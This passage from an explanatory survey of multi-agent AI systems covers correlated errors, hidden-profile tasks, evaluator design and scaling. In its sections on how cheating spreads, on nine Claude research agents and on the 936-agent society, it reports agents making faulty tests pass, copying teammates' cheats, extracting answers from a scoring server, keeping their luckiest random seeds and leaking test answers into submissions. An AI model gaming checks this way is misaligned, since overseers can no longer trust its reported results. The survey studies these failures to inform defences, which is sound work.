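because nearly all its work is in a file of its own. An agent that wrote a fifth of each of five files scores 0.8. A score of zero means that the agent never touched a file that anyone else worked on.

The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, edited the same files but failed to combine their changes. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, about one per agent per hour, but merged few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The merged fraction fell steeply as the groups grew, so adding agents mostly added discarded work.

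Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, mainly because their agents hardly shared any code. The typical agent wrote nearly everything in its own files and left other agents' files alone, so few changes could conflict. A high merge rate therefore does not by itself show better teamwork. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of work on shared files.

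Having each agent keep to its own files can be a reasonable way to build software, and human teams often give each component an owner. It works when the components fit together through clear interfaces agreed in advance, but it becomes a problem when a good solution requires changes in several places at once. A merge rate can't distinguish these cases because it measures how many edits were merged, not whether the finished program is any better.

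In this experiment, the finished games were poor whichever model built them, despite Sonnet 5's better collaboration. They did not run at a speed people could follow, their interfaces were baffling and their first steps were far too hard. Prompts that assigned roles such as programmer and play tester, or appointed one agent as chief executive to give the others their tasks, made little difference.

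Anthropic also didn't report what a single agent would have built in the same 12 hours, so the experiment compares ways of working together but doesn't show whether working together helped. The group had no evaluator that could recognize a bad game, and agents running the same model tend to miss the same problems. The Navier–Stokes agents could argue about whether a step was correct and had a proof checker to verify the final proof. Agents can also ask each other whether a game is fun, but their answers are less reliable because they have never played one for pleasure.

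## Preventing duplicated work and shared errors

Adding agents helps less when they repeat one another's work or make the same mistakes. Both are likely when every agent runs the same model. Builders can reduce both problems, but the evidence is much stronger for some remedies than for others.

### Why copies of a model act alike

All instances of a model have the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given input. If they also have the same prompt, tools and sources, they choose among the same options with the same probabilities. Random sampling varies their wording, but if one approach to a problem is much more probable than the others, most instances will start with it, even if it is a dead end.

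In experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, agents repeatedly made the same choices as one another. In an early version of the game-building task, 18 of 30 agents created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another group, each agent had to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents in this group could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

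A tactic that works for one agent can also fail when they all use it. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### What correlation does to extra attempts

Suppose a problem is equally likely to be within a model's reach, with a 0.1 chance of success per attempt, or out of reach, with no chance at all. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

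0.5 × (1 − 0.9^k)

| Attempts | Chance of a success | Chance if every attempt had an independent 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 40% |
| 50 | 49.7% | 92% |
| 500 | 50% | over 99.9% |

No number of attempts can raise the chance of success above 50%. After 20 failures, the chance that the problem is within reach has dropped from 50% to 11%, and the next attempt has about a 1% chance of success, down from 5% for the first. By then it makes more sense to change the model, the tools or the approach than to launch more copies.

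In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) derive the success rate that a voting team approaches as it grows, which is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

One study tested 13 small open models in teams of up to 30. On school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 agents was right on 54.4% of problems. But a vote among five agents scored only 34.1%. Most of the models had to answer before explaining their reasoning, which probably lowered all these scores. On questions asking for a rough estimate of a quantity, errors shared by all copies of a model made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging the agents' estimates reduced the error by only about 6%.

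For averages, a standard formula gives the number of independent agents that a correlated team is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When agents' errors are correlated, N agents are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Kish's 1965 work. If ρ is 0.2, ten agents are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 4.8, and no team is equivalent to more than five.

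The formula can mislead when only one attempt has to succeed. In the example above, ρ is about 0.05, so the effective number of attempts can reach 19. Nineteen independent attempts with a 5% chance each would succeed 62% of the time, but the true success rate cannot exceed 50%.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Agents can also make the same error because they all rely on the same incomplete evidence. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice and the facts that would correct it are scattered among the group members.

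*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes four agents choosing an escape route. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill, and that the towns across the bridge and through the tunnel are ready to receive people. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge. The other two agents hold the facts that rule out the tunnel. The right choice is the driveway up the hill, but the group will find it only if its members share what they know.

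Anthropic ran similar tests in which four Claude agents chose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The table compares groups to a single agent or person who had all the facts.

| Who decided | Source | Group with divided facts | One member with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | about 85% | near 100% |
| Other Claude models | Anthropic | 17% to 36% | near 100% |
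| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Li and colleagues | 67% | 98% |
| Average of 15 models | Li and colleagues | 30% | 81% |
| People, on three tasks | Li and colleagues | 39% | 60% |

The two sets of tasks differ, so their scores are not comparable. Guessing between two options would be right half the time, but the weaker Claude groups did worse because they usually followed the evidence everyone shared. The gap between Mythos 5 and the rest suggests that better models may partly solve this problem.

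The agents' main difficulty was getting the facts into the discussion. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything in its first message, the scores of GPT-4.1 groups on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Asking agents to share everything worked less well, raising the score from 23% to 47% on three tasks. A short procedure worked much better than asking, raising GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks to 80% and the scores of two Gemini models to more than 70%. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then the agents weighed the evidence and voted.

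Telling one agent to disagree was less reliable. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. Adding agents didn't help. Groups of three chose correctly 51% of the time and groups of seven only 2%, although each of these figures comes from at most seven tasks.

Models also tend to follow a majority when they have no reason to. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options after seeing everyone else's choices. Groups often settled on a single option without being told to agree. Llama 3 70B could do this only in groups of up to about 30, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did so with 1,000 agents. Neither option was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would follow a wrong majority, though the hidden-profile results suggest that many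 would.

### How cheating spreads

An agent that reads a teammate's work can pick up bad habits from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid preregistered each experiment's design, sample size and predictions.

Every agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by checking for the test's input and returning the wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. In most of these experiments, the software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected"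 otherwise.

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In teams whose record was still empty, agents had no example to follow, but 33% cheated, mainly because their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same statement, 30 of 68 cheated.

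Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other workers from copying it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that workers take an accepted label as permission to cheat, and that they can learn a working method from the code even when the cheat was rejected.

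Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, unlabelled. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the rest rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

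Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. In the networks, they held cheating to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In a separate experiment with smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted in the record.

Fourteen of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 94% figure doesn't apply to models in general. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, but that may not hold elsewhere. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The same study found that agents running small open models could lead stronger commercial models to cheat, and that cheats could survive when a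 system combines or selects candidates.

### Nine Claude agents on a research problem

A study Anthropic published in April 2026 shows several of these problems, and some remedies, in a working research system. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) summarises the study, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gives the details.

The agents had to find a way of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem stands in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

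(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong student would reach 80% with true labels, a student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels scores 0.75.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 each had a separate workspace. They could post findings to a forum, store code for the others to use, and submit predictions to a server that returned a score. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

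Each of the nine instances started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine started without directions. Its members quickly settled on similar ideas, and the team scored a little under 0.69, almost triple the human result but well short of the first team's 0.97. Anthropic ran only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference.

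Wen and colleagues tracked the overlap by sorting the agents' ideas into 11 families of methods and calculating the entropy of the mix:

H = −(sum of pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Entropy is 3.2 bits when nine agents work on nine different families, 1 bit when five work on one family and four on another, and 0 when all nine work on the same family. Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions, as its agents concentrated on a few approaches such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

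More detailed instructions made things worse. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, they also clustered around self-training, and many didn't work. A fixed workflow stopped agents from running a small test before a full experiment. For sharing results, the best arrangement copied all findings into each agent's workspace, where the agent could come across findings it wouldn't have searched for. The researchers compared three ways of sharing but didn't test a team without sharing, so the study doesn't show how much the forum contributed.

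The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some tried many random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a training run, and kept the luckiest result. Others extracted the correct answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose or fell. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and still cheated.

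Even without outright cheating, the agents could score their methods an unlimited number of times, which let them fit those methods to the test, so 0.97 probably overstates what they discovered. The best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding one, both well above the human baseline. The second method Anthropic tested scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, the improvement was within the margin of error.

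Converging on one idea isn't always harmful. In a follow-up study, Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of the proposals used the same published technique. The agents still found improvements for all ten problems. If the model's first idea is good, refining it may be a better use of agents than spreading them across different ideas.

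### Assigning different work

A forum alone doesn't prevent duplicated work. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines an existing research system in which two agents started from the same program, built the same feature and got the same score. Both then worked on the next feature too, although one had posted a note claiming it.

In their own system, an adviser agent reads a summary of all the experiments and regularly assigns each worker a different one. When the researchers removed these assignments, average progress fell in every comparison and workers repeatedly built the same feature. The adviser used less than 0.6% of the tokens. Anthropic found that specific ideas work badly, but Claude wrote those ideas before any results came in, while the adviser revises its assignments as evidence arrives.

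Agents can also divide the work without an adviser if they claim tasks from a common queue and can see what the others are doing, as in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026).

Starting agents at different times should also help, because late starters can see what the others have already claimed, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic's 18 identical branch names came from a version in which all the agents started together, and Anthropic reports no comparison with staggered starts.

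### Mixing models

A second model can solve problems that the first cannot. In the earlier example, one model given 20 attempts succeeds 44% of the time. If a second model has the same odds but unrelated blind spots, giving each model ten attempts raises the success rate to 55%, which is more than either could achieve alone with any number of attempts.

Different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models made the same errors even more often, including when they came from different companies, so mixing today's best models may help less than mixing weaker ones did.

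Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, report a much larger benefit from diversity. Their agents ran on three small open models and voted. Sixteen identical agents averaged 65.3% over seven benchmarks. Four agents drawn from different models reached 67.3%, and two agents with different models and different assigned roles reached 67.7%. Roles alone helped less, and it took eight agents with different roles to match the sixteen identical ones. But the score for identical agents was averaged over all three models, including the weakest. A builder would choose the best model, and a team using only that model would be harder to beat. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixed teams outperformed their strongest member at rough estimates, but not at mathematics or multiple-choice questions.

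*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how majority voting can lose the benefit of mixing different models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Mixing models is therefore most promising when an evaluator can recognise the one correct answer among many wrong ones.

### Keeping agents apart before they compare

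Separating agents keeps one agent's early idea from spreading to all of them. Chen, Tong and colleagues studied more than 10,000 research proposals written by groups of agents (*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026). Increasing the group size from three agents to seven raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3. The proposals started out most varied when agents wrote alone before any discussion. Agents divided into subgroups kept criticising one another's ideas for longer.

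These arrangements didn't help every model. Subgroups made o1-mini's ideas less varied, and GPT-5.1's ideas stayed within a narrow range in every arrangement. The islands in FunSearch and the separate groups in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used the same principle on a larger scale.

The benefit of separating workers may appear only in long runs. Zhang, Ji and colleagues normally kept each worker from seeing the others' work or the full history. They tested the effect of this separation on a task where workers tried to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. Without it, the resulting program took 5 to 11 more cycles when the run used 100 million tokens, and 224 more when a full run used a billion.

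Agents working in complete isolation could not combine facts that only one of them knows. A sensible compromise is to let agents work alone first, then have each disclose its evidence before any of them proposes a conclusion. Li and colleagues' results support the disclosure step, and Chen and colleagues' support working alone first, but neither study tested the full sequence on a long research task.

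### Using an independent reviewer

A reviewer that runs the same model as the author may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because the judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves.

Vaid's reviewer ran the same model as the workers and still caught 171 of 172 cheats. It only had to notice when code broke a stated rule, which is easier than judging whether an answer is true. A copy of the model that did the work can therefore be good enough for enforcing clear rules, but a different model or a test is safer for checking answers. In Anthropic's follow-up study, a separate Claude agent read about 1,600 transcripts and found attempted cheating in 39 of them.

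The timing of the review matters too, because other agents may copy a cheat as soon as they see it. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Keeping rejected cheats out of the shared record might work even better, but Vaid leaves that for a future experiment.

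## Checking results that no program can score

The reviewer in Vaid's experiments had a written rule to enforce, and the agents on Navier–Stokes had Lean to verify their proof. Many research results have no such check. For example, no program can score an explanation of why a brain cell reacts to a missing gene. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

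### Why more candidates can mean more errors

Suppose a group of agents proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The judge accepts 9 good hypotheses and about 50 bad ones, so only about 15% of the accepted hypotheses are good.

If p is the share of candidates that are good, a the share of good ones the judge accepts, and f the share of bad ones it accepts, the share of accepted candidates that are good is

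ap / (ap + f(1 − p))

This is Iyengar's formula for an imperfect evaluator, extended to a judge that also misses some good answers. When good candidates are rare, f matters far more than a. Accepting every good hypothesis would raise the share from 15% to only 17%, while cutting false acceptances from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

Generating more hypotheses doesn't change the share of accepted ones that are good. With 10,000, the judge accepts about 585, of which 90 are good. A laboratory that can test 20 accepted hypotheses a year will find about three good ones either way.

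Generating more hypotheses can even reduce the number of good ones the laboratory finds. Agents often try the most promising ideas first, so suppose only 0.1% of the next 9,000 hypotheses are good. The share of good hypotheses among all those accepted then falls to about 3%, and 20 tests will find fewer than one good hypothesis on average, which is worse than if the laboratory had stopped at the first 1,000.

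Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, ran into this bottleneck with their own agents. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that within weeks the agents wrote a large number of notes, formal proofs and paper-length drafts in five areas of physical science and optimization theory. The agents also proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth area that nobody has carried out. They produced work faster than the two researchers could review it, and a full review would take an estimated several months.

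### Nearly 2,000 agents on one set of brain data

In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research presented a project that produced biological hypotheses on a similar scale. As the title of OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* suggests, the agents looked for leads, which are observations worth a follow-up experiment.

Shi and colleagues had already posted the data in March 2026 with a preprint, *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*. They used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to disrupt 1,947 disease-related genes in the brains of living mice. As Stanford's Luo Lab explains, the method spreads the disruptions across the tissue so that different cells carry different ones. Sequencing then shows which gene each cell has lost and how active its other genes are. Working in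 a living brain is harder than working in a dish, but it keeps the cells in the circuits where disease would affect them. The atlas covers 7.7 million cell nuclei, or at most about 4,000 per disrupted gene, spread over many cell types.

The material divides naturally by gene. *Тысячи ИИ-агентов OpenAI за 32 минуты перелопатили данные миллионов клеток мозга* (Antipov, 2026) describes 1,946 agents running on GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model. Each agent received one gene disruption, studied how the cells had changed, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. A program then combined their reports into a searchable map connecting genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible mechanisms.

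One of the main leads depended on combining the reports. It concerns Tsc1 and Tsc2, two genes that help control cell growth. Losing either gene had a similar effect in several groups of neurons. In the cerebellum, however, losing Tsc2 changed the activity of dozens of genes involved in signalling between nerve cells, while losing Tsc1 had no such strong effect. An agent with data on only one of the genes could not have seen this difference. It is interesting because mutations in either gene can cause tuberous sclerosis, but people with TSC2 mutations more often have problems in the cerebellum.

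Another lead concerns Dctn1, a gene that helps move material around inside neurons. Mutations in it can cause Perry syndrome, a rare disease that resembles Parkinson's. When the gene was missing, cells increased the activity of genes that produce cholesterol. The agents connected this with earlier work on cholesterol transport and suggested that neurons make more cholesterol when they can't distribute it normally. The researchers propose testing whether cholesterol moves to different places inside neurons after Dctn1 is disrupted, and whether restoring its normal distribution protects the cells. At the end of October 2026, neither lead had yet been tested in such experiments.

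The whole analysis took 32 minutes. PerturbAI estimates that one person working through the genes in sequence would need several months to a year, but nobody timed a person doing it. If every agent ran for the full 32 minutes, they did about 1,040 hours of work in total, which would have taken a single agent about six weeks. But an expert who spent an hour on each of the 1,946 reports would need nearly a full working year to read them.

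To evaluate the project, biologists read only a small sample. They assessed novelty, supporting evidence, priority for follow-up and confidence (凤凰网, *OpenAI联手PerturbAI*, 2026). They also compared reports from the distributed system with reports by a single agent, without knowing which was which. In 60 judgments across 20 pairs of reports, they preferred the distributed system's report 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, with 5 ties (EconoTimes, *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing*, 2026).

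This is decent evidence that dividing the work produced reports that biologists find more useful. Judgments of the same pair are probably correlated, so the uncertainty is closer to that of 20 observations than 60, or about 19 percentage points either way. Even the low end of that range favours the distributed system. It is less clear why. With the largest workload, the distributed system cited more than 700 sources, while the single agent cited 11. A single agent with the same total budget might have closed much of that gap by working through the genes one at a time and clearing its context after each.

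The preferences also can't show whether the explanations are true. An expert may prefer a wrong explanation with good references to a correct one with few. In EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026), Sarah Teichmann, a founding co-chair of the Human Cell Atlas, describes the benefit more modestly, saying that AI could help researchers turn unexpected observations into questions to test.

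### Ranking hypotheses by tournament

A laboratory with 1,946 leads and room for 20 experiments needs a way to rank them. Google's AI co-scientist does this with a tournament. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which ran on Gemini 2.0.

A scientist states a research goal, and a supervisor agent distributes the work among specialised agents. One generates hypotheses from the literature and from simulated debates between experts. Another reviews them for correctness and novelty. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, using a multi-turn debate for the leading ones and a single short comparison for the rest. Other agents rewrite and combine the best hypotheses, identify near-duplicates, and summarise common criticisms so that later rounds can avoid the same problems.

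The comparisons produce an Elo rating, the system chess players use. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, gains points when it wins and loses them when it loses. In the standard formula, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. A hundred hypotheses form 4,950 possible pairs, so the system doesn't compare them all. It favours matches between similar hypotheses and matches that involve new or highly rated ones.

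Picking the better of two hypotheses is often easier for a model than scoring each out of ten. But the Elo ratings computed from these comparisons are relative, so one hypothesis will finish first even if all of them are wrong.

Gottweis and colleagues used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with known answers, to test whether the ratings tracked quality. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. On open research goals, which have no answer key, ratings rose as the system used more computation. This is weaker evidence because the same system wrote the hypotheses and judged the matches. Experts also compared outputs for 11 research goals, a small sample, and on average preferred the co-scientist's to those of other models.

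Ranking hypotheses with an unreliable judge still helps, but it loses most of the benefit of generating many of them. Suppose the hypotheses' quality and the judge's scores both follow bell curves. The best of 10 hypotheses, as chosen by a perfect judge, is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in quality, while the top-scoring one of 10,000 is on average only 1.2 above it if the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with quality. Improving the judge can therefore help more than generating a thousand times as many hypotheses.

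Laboratories tested some of the co-scientist's hypotheses in three areas. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, several of the existing compounds it proposed as treatments, including KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells in culture. For liver fibrosis, or scarring, it proposed kinds of drug target, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced signs of scarring in organoids, small lab-grown clusters of human liver tissue. In the third case, the system took two days to propose how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had already found the same mechanism in experiments but not yet published it.

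These successes show that the system can propose ideas that pass a first test, but they are weaker evidence of originality. New Scientist reported that the material given to the system on the bacterial question included a 2023 paper by the same team, which already contained an important part of the answer. A compound that inhibits cells in a dish may also still fail to treat patients. Human experts helped choose which compounds to test, so the results don't show how well the Elo ratings alone would have done. To measure that, a laboratory would have to test both high-rated and low-rated hypotheses without knowing which were which.

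### A society of 936 agents

When research consists of running programs, a reviewer can run the code as well as read the argument. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest test so far of how much this helps. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, led the study with collaborators at MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and other institutions.

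Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies. The people running the laboratories provided hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents posted their studies to a common server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they created. Most of the studies trained or examined fairly small language models with public weights, so other agents could repeat the experiments.

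The agents handled numbers well. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported figures to the files behind them. Agents acting as auditors recalculated headline findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents were evidently willing to publish negative results.

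In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal whose referees were also agents. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. At first the referees read only the text. In a small test, they found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts were broken, a draft that drew an objection would have only a 52% chance of being broken. The agent editing the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one."

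When the laboratory ran out of credit and the referees stopped, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, the editor found that none of the code did what the submissions claimed. One program looked up the correct answers, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the right answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked test answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

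A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the stored data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Rejecting every study with a major criticism would have been wrong about half the time, and accepting every study with only minor ones would have let many errors through. The criticisms were still useful as a list of things to test.

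The agents did much worse at interpreting their results, which running code can't check. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed, although a small experiment can easily miss a real one. The journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by a limit on how often they could call a model, and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Rerunning the code wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because it would have produced the same plot.

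In the same study, two Gemini models compared 202 agent papers with 202 matching human preprints, with the authors' names removed. On a ten-point scale, agent papers scored about two points higher for rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence, but 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. All of the agents' overall advantage came from the first laboratory, which followed a structured procedure for replicating results. These scores deserve little weight because the judges were models reading text, and all 21 configurations of text-only judges in the study failed a basic check that used text with scrambled words.

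A comparison of papers on continual learning, which concerns how models can keep learning without forgetting, relies less on overall impressions.

| Share of papers that | 125 agent studies | 166 human conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built themselves. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which favour new methods and positive results, while the agent studies had not been through any such selection. A fairer comparison would include the human papers that the conferences rejected. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain a difference between 20% and 90%.

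In separate controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Similarly, if agents in a tournament see the ratings while they are still generating ideas, an early mistake by the judge may determine what they all work on.

### Choosing a substitute for an evaluator

Each substitute answers a narrower question than "is this result right?"

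| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads the text | Possible weaknesses to investigate | Whether a weakness affects the result |
| A tournament between candidates | Which candidates the judge prefers | Errors that the judge shares with the authors |
| An agent reruns or inspects the code | Whether the numbers follow from the data and the code does what the paper claims | Whether the numbers support the conclusion |
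| Human experts read the result | Whether it is plausible, new and worth pursuing | A plausible explanation that happens to be false |
| A laboratory runs an experiment | Whether a predicted effect occurs under the conditions tested | Whether the effect has the proposed cause or matters in patients |

The easier checks are most useful for reducing the number of candidates that need the more demanding ones. In Anthropic's search for unusual enzymes, according to 爱范儿's *AI新药摸到返老还童门槛？* (2026), 950 Claude agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, using 210 million tokens, they narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20.

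An agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats that resembled CRISPR in the DNA next to one candidate. Researchers already knew of related enzymes, but had overlooked the repeats and a neighbouring gene of unknown function. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and found that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs, as CRISPR repeats do. This supports the resemblance but doesn't establish what the system does, and nobody yet knows whether it can cut, copy or insert DNA.

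Experiments can also improve the next round of hypotheses. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026) compared an agent that revised its hypotheses after seeing experimental results with a baseline that relied only on what the model had learned in training. Across 800 replicated runs on a task that involved finding changes in images of cells, feedback increased discoveries by 53.4%. A laboratory with room for 20 experiments may therefore do better with four rounds of five than with all 20 at once, though it would take longer.

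Another way to relieve the bottleneck is to review ideas before agents use computation to pursue them. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes that agents compete for grants from a limited pool of computation, with other agents reviewing the proposals. A person would control only the size of the pool and the calls for proposals. This would reduce the number of finished results to check. But a proposal has no code to run and no data to recalculate, so reviewers would have to judge it from the text alone, which the agent journal's referees did badly.

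Combining checks works well only if they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, the first judge accepted 585 of 10,000 hypotheses, and about 15% of those were good. A second check with the same error rates but unrelated errors would leave about 106, of which 77% are good. Twenty laboratory tests would then find about 15 good hypotheses instead of 3. A copy of the first judge would repeat all its mistakes and accept the same 585.

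A builder can measure a judge's error rates before relying on it by mixing in candidates whose quality is already known. The agent journal's test, which used broken and corrected versions of the same drafts, is a good model because it also exposes a judge that objects to everything, but a builder would need more than its 16 pairs. If a judge accepts 5 of 100 bad candidates, its true rate of accepting bad candidates could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If 1% of all candidates are good, as before, then anywhere from 8% to 31% of those the judge accepts could be good. Testing the judge on 1,000 bad candidates would narrow that range to between 12% and 19%.

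## Choosing how many agents to run

Adding agents usually finishes a job sooner but uses more tokens. A builder can also keep the running time the same and use the extra agents to improve the result. Toby Ord's *Swarm Scaling* (2026) describes these tradeoffs with a single number, the parallelism exponent.

### What four agents are worth

Ord starts from a group of four agents that needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to perform equally well. Each of the four therefore wrote about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since they ran in parallel, the group could in theory finish in about half the time. If the group had needed no extra tokens, it could have finished in a quarter of the time.

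Suppose N agents, each writing t tokens, do as well as one agent writing N^λ × t tokens. If the exponent λ is 1, nothing is lost, and if it is 0, the extra agents add nothing. In Ord's case N is 4 and each agent writes half of what the single agent did, so

4^λ × ½ = 1

This gives 4^λ = 2 and λ = 0.5. Four agents are worth two.

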